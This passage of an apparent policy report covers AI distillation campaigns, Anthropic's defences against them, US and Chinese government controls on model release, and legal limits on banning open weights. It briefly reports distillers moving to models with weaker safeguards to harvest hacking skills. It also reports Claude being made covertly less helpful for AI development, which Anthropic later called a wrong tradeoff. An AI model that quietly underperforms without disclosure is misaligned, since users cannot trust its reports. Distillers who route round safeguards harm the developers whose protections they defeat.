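### What Anthropic did to stop it

By September, Anthropic was showing users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, which makes a transcript less useful for training other models. It also used classifiers to detect extraction and required some suspicious customers to prove their identity.

In October, Anthropic announced further protections for its models' reasoning. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that they cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, reports that the protections wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests and that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. These figures come from Anthropic, which can count only the extraction it detects.

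Anthropic has also tried to limit rivals' use of Claude for purposes other than copying it. In June it made Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping to build frontier models, for example by working on the systems that train them. Users would not be able to see these limits, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison. After a backlash, an Anthropic spokesperson apologised and told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) of *Fortune* that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

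Distillers may simply switch to another company's models when one company defends its own. Anthropic says that Z.ai's researchers first tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

### Whether followers could keep pace without access

Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, but distillers got access through resellers. To keep them out, a government would have to make developers either check every customer's identity or stop selling their best models to the public.

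Anthropic never released Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software, to the public, and says it saw no attempts to distil it. Five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build such attacks too. So a developer can reach a dangerous capability without access to the model that had it first. But Z.ai may have needed other closed models, if Anthropic is right that it harvested solutions to hacking problems from one of them while developing GLM-5.3.

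There is good evidence that Chinese developers can do most of the work themselves. Pre-training is usually the most expensive stage, and distillation contributes little to it. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro. R1 showed that a model can learn to reason by training on problems with checkable answers. Developers can now also use their own models to help with research. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 36.6 on PostTrain Bench, which tests how well a model can train other models, compared with 41.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 34.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

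They may also be growing less dependent on American chips. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Korean news site Digital Today, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend hardware.

The evidence of dependence is mostly about post-training, which produced the latest gains. Companies went to great trouble to get Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to help build its training systems, and without access to Claude it would lose that help as well as the transcripts.

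Even so, distillation has not let developers of open models copy every frontier capability. *K2-Horizon* reports a test in which models looked for known errors in mathematical papers. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the errors, and GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, found 51.5%. Six open-weight models together found fewer than GPT-6 Astra alone.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much worse their models would be without the harvested data. Anthropic's October defences may eventually reveal this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published three weeks later, was still close to the frontier, but Moonshot had presumably finished most of the training with data it already had. Models these companies begin training in 2027 will be a fairer test, provided other American developers have closed the same gaps.

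A complete cut-off of distillation would probably lengthen the lag by some months, mostly in coding and agent work, where the distillation campaigns concentrated. It seems unlikely to stop followers who can pre-train large models and run reinforcement learning on their own. Access to advanced chips may limit them more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

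If a president ordered companies to withhold their best models from the public, foreign developers would take longer to catch up, but American newspapers, law firms and opposition parties would also lose access to those models. The order would hurt these groups sooner than it would hurt the Chinese government, and open-weight models would be the best they could get.

### Whether cheap copies starve the frontier

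Critics of distillation often argue that it will eventually stop progress at the frontier, because the company that pays for the research will be unable to afford its next model if a follower copies the result for a fraction of the cost and sells it for less. The House committees complain that Chinese developers offer models "at prices American developers struggle to match", and that state investment funds and subsidised compute help them bear heavy losses.

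Prices in 2026 only partly support this objection. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts this with R1 and finds that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Large models are expensive to run, even for a company that saved money on training them. A frontier developer also has several months in which nobody can sell a copy of its newest model, and many customers will pay extra for the best model. The objection is stronger for older models, because open-weight competitors can push their prices down towards the cost of running them.

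If copying cut frontier developers' revenue sharply, they would need someone else to pay for training. Governments are the obvious candidates, and they would probably want a say in how the models were used. Chinese state capital has already helped to fund DeepSeek. Open-weight competition could therefore give an American president more influence over the frontier companies than they would have accepted while customers were funding them.

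## The government record: US attempts to control AI models, 2023–2026

On the afternoon of June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models. By that night the company had taken them offline for all its customers. The government has done nothing comparable to an open-weight model, partly because no order could recall the copies people have already downloaded. But officials also considered and then dropped several measures that would have made Chinese open models much harder to use in the United States. Officials can change their minds, so a limit on executive power that depends on their restraint is weaker than one that comes from the technology.

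### Early decisions to leave open weights alone

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of models with public weights. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the study in July 2024 and recommended that the government monitor such models but not restrict them for the time being. Its chapter on competition, *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, predicted that open weights would help small companies build products but would not have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, because training those takes so much compute. The second prediction looks too pessimistic now that Kimi models have come so close to the frontier. The chapter also warned that open models could make the market look more competitive than it is, because a few companies would still control most of the compute.

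In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also contained the first US export controls on model weights, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The controls applied to closed models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Companies could not send the weights of such a model to China, Russia or other countries under an arms embargo. In most of the rest of the world, only companies based in the United States or a group of close allies could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

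The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, so a company that could not send its weights to one customer in Beijing could legally publish them for anyone to download. Even without this exemption, the compute threshold would have missed some strong open models. Pre-training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would scrap the rule, which it called too complex and a threat to American innovation. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Until that spring, the administration seemed more worried about holding back American companies than about who had their models.

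### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

That changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing the most capable models before release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* sets out the steps. The NSA uses a classified method to test a new model's hacking ability and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access 30 days before "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier plan had given the government 90 days.

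The order did not define "trusted partner" or set a date by which everyone else would get the model. Just Security pointed out that a model could therefore stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely, if its developer agreed. But the order did not rely on an act of Congress, and Just Security expected the courts to block any attempt to make such a scheme compulsory without one.

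Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power, export controls. The Commerce Department applied them to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released widely that week, and to the more advanced Mythos 5, which only a limited group could use. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the directive barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic said the directive arrived that afternoon and did not specify the security concerns behind it.

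Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not tell which customers were foreign nationals. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since US export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The company called the episode a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

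The Commerce Department lifted the limits on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic restored the models on July 1, nineteen days after withdrawing them.

The June 2 order contains a clause stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the directive a stark contradiction of that clause. The directive did contradict the clause in spirit, but the clause limits only what its own section of the order authorises, and Commerce has separate powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the Diffusion Rule. It is still unclear whether that Act allows officials to cut off foreign users of an online service at a few hours' notice without giving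 reasons. Anthropic complied, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

OpenAI was the next company affected. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it had just seen Commerce act against a competitor. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for wide release.

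The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank and frequent critic of Trump, concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. It warns that a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic one. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The think tank also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Still, the example shows how control over release dates could lead to the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

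Open models gave Anthropic's customers a partial substitute in June. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the best open model released that month, was about six months behind the frontier. Customers could also go back to older closed models. The directive therefore left them at most about six months behind the frontier, for less than three weeks. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, Commerce could still have shut down Anthropic's own service, but customers with enough chips could have kept running their own copies, and others could have looked for a host abroad.

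### The August framework and the campaign for open weights

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, and decided not to publish it. Under the framework, developers can submit closed models for government review on agreed security terms. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, it also explicitly states that nothing in it should be considered a restriction on open models after their release.

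The exemption as Axios describes it leaves room for officials to ask a company such as Amazon to delay publishing its weights. Until publication, the government can reach an American developer of an open model as easily as it can reach Anthropic or OpenAI.

A voluntary framework works because American companies want good relations with their government, but Chinese developers such as Moonshot have no such reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Officials could have paired it with separate measures against Chinese models, but in August they did not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than it fears Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption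 could help Chinese companies, though he doubts that was the intention.

The administration had also just heard from much of the American technology industry. On July 24 more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against early restrictions on open models. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that a ban would be the wrong response because people defending computer systems need models as good as the attackers'. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

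Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the letter, as did OpenAI, whose main products are closed. Anthropic did not. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud computing, so they earn money when customers run open models, whoever developed them. The letter defends open weights as a source of American leadership and does not mention Chinese models. Nobody outside the administration can say how much the letter influenced the framework.

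### Measures against Chinese models that officials dropped

In 2025, the Trump administration considered at least four measures against Chinese open models, according to anonymous sources cited in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may receive US technology only under licence.
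- The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI developers, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

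Officials who did not want regulation to slow innovation stopped all four. The hosting order would probably have affected users most. No company can guarantee the security of a model with trillions of parameters, so many hosts would have dropped Chinese models to avoid the liability, and the order would have worked much like a ban.

Adding a developer to the Entity List would not make its models illegal to use, although Axios describes a listing as a way to cut off American access. The list restricts what people may supply to a company, and someone who downloads weights from a public website supplies nothing to the developer. A listing would make it harder for the developer to buy American chips and software, and it might deter American companies from doing business with the developer. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, on the list in January 2025, and the company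 has since published several of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek was nearly added to the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a committee of several US agencies approved listing it in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services. Such approval normally leads to a listing, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Axios reports a different motive, and both may have played a part.

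Kimi K3 reopened the debate in July 2026. By then Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had opposed restrictions, had left, and officials concerned about national security had gained influence. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. One of Axios's sources said that those developers or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. Another source expected no ban but slower pressure through purchasing rules, the threat of being added to the Entity List, and public campaigns against American companies that use Chinese models. Events since July have mostly matched the second source's prediction.

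### The DeepSeek ban in federal agencies

On July 24, the date of the industry letter, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order against DeepSeek, but did not publish it until October 20. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products from government systems. Agencies must also remove other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, which presumably includes an American company's software that uses downloaded DeepSeek weights.

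DHS gave several reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the security services have wide legal access to companies' systems. People who open an account give DeepSeek personal information, and officials' prompts could reveal something about government work. These are good reasons for an agency to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but they do not apply to weights that an agency downloads and runs on its own computers, because the prompts stay on those computers. Only DHS's warning that the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws applies to both the app and the downloaded weights.

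The order rests on a 2018 law about security risks in government purchasing. A council of agencies recommends which suppliers to exclude. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the armed forces and the Director of National Intelligence for the spy agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The DHS order does not cover national security systems, but TechCrunch reports that a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek on some of them.

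Agencies had 60 days from the order to ask for an exception. If that period began on July 24, it ended on September 22, four weeks before the public learned of the order. The agencies presumably received the order directly, but a small software supplier might not have known that its product was at risk.

The law gives officials little power beyond federal agencies and their contractors. The government's rules for these orders, on GovInfo, require a private organisation to remove a product from its own systems only if the organisation is a federal contractor or subcontractor covered by the order. A newspaper or hospital with no federal contracts can keep using DeepSeek. The order also names only one developer, so an agency can still buy a product built on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are newer and in several respects more capable. Although the order is the most direct action the administration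 is known to have taken against an open-weight model, it removed DeepSeek from use by the executive's own staff and left it available to the public.

### From models to chips in November

The US government has acted more readily against how Chinese developers build their models than against the models themselves. In April 2026 the White House promised in a memo to help American companies detect unauthorised distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cyber defence agency jointly accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". As of mid-October, however, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is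 Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify who is using their chips. Chinese companies cannot buy the most advanced American chips, but they have rented remote access to them in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Commerce also tightened licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that chips will reach unauthorised users.

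Eight days later Commerce added seven companies to the Entity List. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The other six are affiliates of Megaspeed, which provides computing power to Chinese customers. Officials cited the risk that these companies would divert chips to China, and did not cite Alibaba's publication of open models. The investigation of Megaspeed had begun in 2024. Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

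These measures could affect open models more than anything the government has done to the models directly. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Kimi model came out three months behind the frontier, someone who used only Kimi models would be nine months behind just before the next release on a six-month schedule, and fifteen months behind on a twelve-month schedule. Releases from other developers would reduce this lag, although the same rules may slow some of them too.

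The forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the November rule does not impose by itself. Chinese developers could also turn to domestic chips, as Z.ai says it did for GLM-5.2. In early December the rule was only three weeks old, too recent for its effects to show in published models. By then the government had not announced a general ban on publishing, hosting or downloading open weights.

### Which legal tools reach whom

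American officials have tools for controlling developers, hosts and government buyers, but very little that works on a private copy.

| Tool | Whom it reaches | Use so far | Effect on private copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive | Developers under US jurisdiction | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None |
| Entity List | Suppliers of a listed company | Zhipu and a unit of Alibaba, but not DeepSeek | None |
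| Rules on chips and remote access | Chip sellers and overseas data centres | November 2026 | None, but fewer new models to copy |
| Hosting order or supply-chain rules | Companies that host or sell a model in the United States | Officials considered both in 2025 and dropped them | Little, unless the rules also covered private use |
| Exclusion and removal order | Federal agencies and some contractors | DeepSeek, July 2026 | None outside government work |

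In 2024 the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty, but Kaspersky could no longer send them updates, and antivirus software becomes useless without frequent updates. A similar ban on a foreign open-weight model would do less damage at first, because downloaded weights keep working as well as before, but the damage would grow as better models came out.

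A ban could also push American commercial hosts out of the market, which may matter more than its effect on private copies. An organisation with its own data centre could still run the model itself, but a small campaign group would have to send its requests to a host abroad or accept a weaker model.

To reach private copies, the government would need a law against having or using certain weights, and then some way to find them. Officials could search a company's servers with a warrant. Finding a file on a disk in someone's home would take the kind of surveillance that Bostrom describes. No US official is known to have proposed such surveillance.

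### Whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights

American developers also publish open weights, and a law banning this would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The encryption cases *Bernstein* and *Junger* suggest that the First Amendment can protect source code, but weights are harder to classify.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to build a model but not the weights. Courts have tended to give more protection to code that people use to explain ideas to each other than to code that only instructs a machine. Weights look more like the second kind, because nobody can learn much by reading a list of 2.8 trillion numbers, whereas a programmer can learn how an algorithm works by reading it.

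A reasonable reply is that researchers study weights with software, learn how a model represents ideas and publish the results, which they cannot do as thoroughly with a closed model. No court has settled the question, but one might accept that publishing weights communicates something to these researchers, even if most people download a model simply to use it. Mark and Scher support controls on dangerous AI, so a lawyer for an open-weight developer would surely weigh the precedents differently.

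The government could lose on this point and still win. Courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before publication, but they allow some licensing systems with good procedures, such as quick decisions and access to a judge. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for model releases could pass this test. The June directive against Anthropic would have been a poor template for one, because it came without an explanation and took effect immediately.

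Research papers have stronger protection. If the government classified AI research, it would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The United States might therefore be able to stop a company from publishing a model but not stop its researchers from explaining how they trained it. Because Chinese developers already learn a great deal from published methods, a ban on publishing models would slow the spread of models much more than the spread of the knowledge needed to make them.

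Chinese developers such as Moonshot have no First Amendment rights in China, but their American users may have some. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist publications until the addressee asked for them. A user who wanted to download Moonshot's Kimi K3 could argue that a ban interfered with a similar right to receive information. That argument is weaker if weights are not speech.

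In January 2025, however, the court upheld a law that required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell it or lose access to the American market. The court relied mainly on the risk that China could collect data on Americans. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app better than a ban on its model weights, because the weights send no data to China when run on an American computer.

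Congress could probably restrict the publication of dangerous weights, but a president who acted alone might well lose in court. The Supreme Court expects agencies to have clear permission from Congress before they make decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher therefore think a licensing system would require new legislation, although emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. But when Trump tried to ban TikTok under an emergency law in 2020, federal judges blocked him, partly because the law exempts "informational materials". If weights fall under that exemption, the president could not use the law to stop Americans from downloading them.

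### What Washington could not do and what it chose not to do

Two of the limits on the US executive apply no matter who is president. The executive cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and it cannot order a company in Beijing to keep a new model secret. Both limits would have applied to a president determined to suppress Kimi K3 in July 2026, regardless of what the courts allowed.

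In most of the other cases where the government did not act, it chose not to. The administration could have put DeepSeek on the Entity List, since its own committee had approved this. It could have issued the warning about Chinese developers, which needed no new law, and it could have tried the hosting order and let the courts decide whether it was legal. DHS could have asked its council to examine Moonshot and Alibaba as well as DeepSeek. Officials could have asked American developers to delay publishing their models, as they asked OpenAI to do with its closed model.

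The survival of open models in the United States therefore doesn't prove that the government can't restrict them. Nobody has tested how well a hosting ban would work. The reported reasons for the government's restraint were support for innovation, a truce with Beijing and distrust of the large closed developers, any of which could change with a new adviser or a trade dispute.

Political pressure partly constrained these choices, however. American companies use Chinese open models because they are cheap and nearly as good as domestic ones, so a ban would raise costs for businesses that lobby the government. More than 200 organisations publicly defended open weights within two weeks of Kimi K3's launch. Nobody organised a comparable campaign when Fable 5 went offline in June, although that outage was short and customers had alternatives. In the 1990s, software companies that were losing sales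 abroad similarly helped to end the export rules on encryption.

Open weights may thus restrain a president partly because restricting them would cost many people money. This protection is political, and it could fail quickly after a serious attack with an open model. Until then, each new company that builds a product on open weights adds a little to the financial losses a ban would cause.

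## The government record: China's choice to allow or stop open releases

Most of the leading open-weight models come from companies that Beijing can order to keep their weights secret, so how much these models limit executive power in other countries depends partly on whether Beijing keeps allowing open releases. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese officials could have stopped the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they presumably did not see it as an unacceptable risk. In October 2026, they drafted export rules that would make it easier to stop the release of later models.

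### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

According to Webster, publishing weights has benefited China in several ways. Companies around the world now use Alibaba's Qwen models in their daily work, and some may later buy Chinese cloud services. The attention DeepSeek received showed other startups that an open release could attract investors and staff. Publishing also lets developers short of chips leave some of the serving to other companies while they train their next models. Cheap open models also threaten the high prices American developers charge, which may please Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls.

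China's official support for open source is older than language models. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from the country's 2017 national AI plan, where it meant sharing software and technical advances in general. Xi Jinping used the phrase again at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, calling on countries to encourage openness, cooperation and sharing. Some observers concluded that China would keep publishing its models whatever the risk.

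Webster thinks they misread the speech. The first of Xi's four views was openness, but the second was that AI must stay secure and controllable, and he closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders routinely pair development with security, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving them equal weight. In Webster's view, Beijing supports open models but has not decided how much risk to accept for them. Officials' actions that summer fit this view better than the simpler reading, because the commerce ministry was already discussing limits on open models with the companies that make them.

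Open release also benefits a country most when it is catching up. It can win users by giving away a model slightly worse than the ones its rivals sell, and it has no lead to lose. China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies hints at how the government behaves once it is ahead. In July 2025 the government added several methods for making lithium-ion batteries. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the additions are a sign of confidence that China leads the world in this technology. If a Chinese developer overtook the American frontier, officials might start to control models in the same way.

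### Why open models are unlikely to weaken the Party at home

Webster doubts that Beijing will stop open releases once dissidents start using the models to get round censorship and organise a revolt, as people often speculate. Webster's main reason is that the Party already controls the places where people would have to organise. People in China face several layers of identity checks and surveillance when they go online and use platforms that reach large audiences, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign once it tried to reach many people, whether or not AI had helped to write it.

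The models themselves are a further obstacle, because developers train some political discipline into the weights before release. China also has detailed rules on censorship and monitoring for AI services hosted in the country. A dissident could avoid those services by running a model privately, but the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Webster adds that if discontent grew too widespread for the state to repress, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

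Political training looks like the weakest of these obstacles, since anyone with enough chips can fine-tune it away. The American company Perplexity did this to DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release. The cost of hardware is a real barrier only for the largest models, because models that run on a home computer trail the frontier by about a year. Control of communication is much harder to get around, because a model can help someone write a pamphlet but doesn't give them a safe way to distribute it.

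Davidson and colleagues' argument that widespread AI keeps a leader in check also relies on courts, legislators and rival politicians who can act independently. China has no legal opposition party, and its courts answer to the Communist Party. The people best placed to challenge Xi are probably other senior officials, who can presumably get good models whether or not the weights are public.

Webster's case rests on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts and on what officials have allowed. Officials could be wrong about what a population with good AI might do. But a government that can veto each release will probably block any model it sees as a danger to its rule, so the models it allows are likely to be ones it can tolerate. Kimi K3 could therefore make it harder for an American president to monopolize AI while barely limiting Xi at home.

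### The talks on limiting foreign access

Hacking is a more likely reason for Beijing to change its policy. In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, says the talks covered both closed and open models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under national security law, and limiting who could invest in AI startups. Two of the sources thought any restrictions might apply only to future models.

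In May, legal experts had proposed stricter rules at a roundtable summarized in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The state would bar developers from publishing the most sensitive frontier models or restrict those models to domestic use. The Chinese leadership would then have access to models that foreigners could not download, much as American officials had access to Claude Mythos.

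Reuters' sources said officials feared that Washington would use Mythos against Chinese systems. That fear is a reason for China to build a similar model, but not in itself a reason to keep it closed. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, gave a reason for keeping such a model closed in an interview with Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post*. He said that as open models approach Mythos's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

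Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with all its hacking capabilities after these talks, and Beijing did not stop it. So officials seem willing to accept considerable risk, or they were not ready to act in August.

### What the October draft covers

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the export catalogue. Companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's banned list, and they need a licence to export those on its restricted list. The draft would add 40 technologies, 14 of them banned and 26 restricted. Twenty-three concern AI, and the others concern solar power and biomedicine.

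The proposed bans cover large models trained on China's "core data", the legal category for data most important to national security and the economy. They also cover high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) if their main purpose is defence, core government work or running critical information systems. Another ban covers technology that uses AI to generate and keep changing malicious code.

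Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would be restricted whatever their size. The core technology of a large model would also be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) applies these tests to current models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it ranks in the top ten. A developer cannot escape the rules by making a smaller or more efficient model, since any open model close to the frontier is likely to meet the ranking condition. Which models met that condition would depend heavily on whose ranking officials used.

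Other restricted items include AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws, the design of AI chips, and the fast links that join chips in large clusters. Some agent technology would also be restricted, such as systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once.

A restricted model can still reach foreigners in several ways. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's answers to reporters about how it would treat these routes.

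| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | No control |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| Deployment on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Other local deployment abroad | Licence |
| App, website, or API (an interface for customers' programs) | No control |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | No control |

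The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. The draft therefore does not cover published weights, and Beijing could not have retrieved those copies anyway.

For new open releases, the ministry says that automatic licences will let developers publish more or less as soon as they file. The Chinese draft still goes further than the American AI Diffusion Rule, which did not restrict publication, because it treats publication as an export that needs permission. Officials could presumably withdraw the promise of automatic approval later and review each model before release, while keeping the rest of the system. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke makes a similar point in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), writing that Beijing is making clear that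 it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

The bans may also matter more than the promise suggests, because an automatic licence cannot help a developer whose technology is on the banned list. GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model, but it can write attack code, and officials could argue that a successor that is better at hacking falls under the ban on AI-generated malware. Nothing they have announced shows that they intend to read the rule so broadly.

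The draft rules are lightest when the Chinese company keeps the weights. A foreign newspaper that uses Kimi through Moonshot's API needs no licence, but Moonshot can cut it off, and Beijing can do so through Moonshot. The draft lets Chinese developers sell unlimited API access but gives the government a say over the downloads that would make foreign users independent.

### Whether the rules are in force

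The draft was open for comment until November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The last revision of the catalogue took about six and a half months, much longer than the comment period. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* dates the start of that consultation to January 2, and the government issued the result on July 15, 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would become final in late April 2027.

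One part took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft lists. They decide for themselves whether a technology is covered. On the form, they enter the recipient, country, intended use and expected value, which suits a sale better than a file anyone can download.

Registration has not stopped open releases so far. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for open release and licensing abroad. MiniMax's registration includes some models it has not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). On November 4, nineteen days after the draft appeared, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the draft's size threshold.

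The CCTV-linked post was meant to reassure foreign customers and investors, so its account of a smooth process should be read with some caution. In it, two lawyers who took part in the consultations said the government had changed technical details of the draft since an early version a few months before and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Chinese developers evidently have some influence over the rules, although they cannot sue the government over them as American companies might.

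### How quickly the released models would lose value

Beijing can stop developers in China from releasing new open models, but it cannot stop people from using the ones already released. Those older models would then become less useful relative to the frontier. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model on December 3, 2026. That lag would grow by a month every month if nobody in any country released a better open model.

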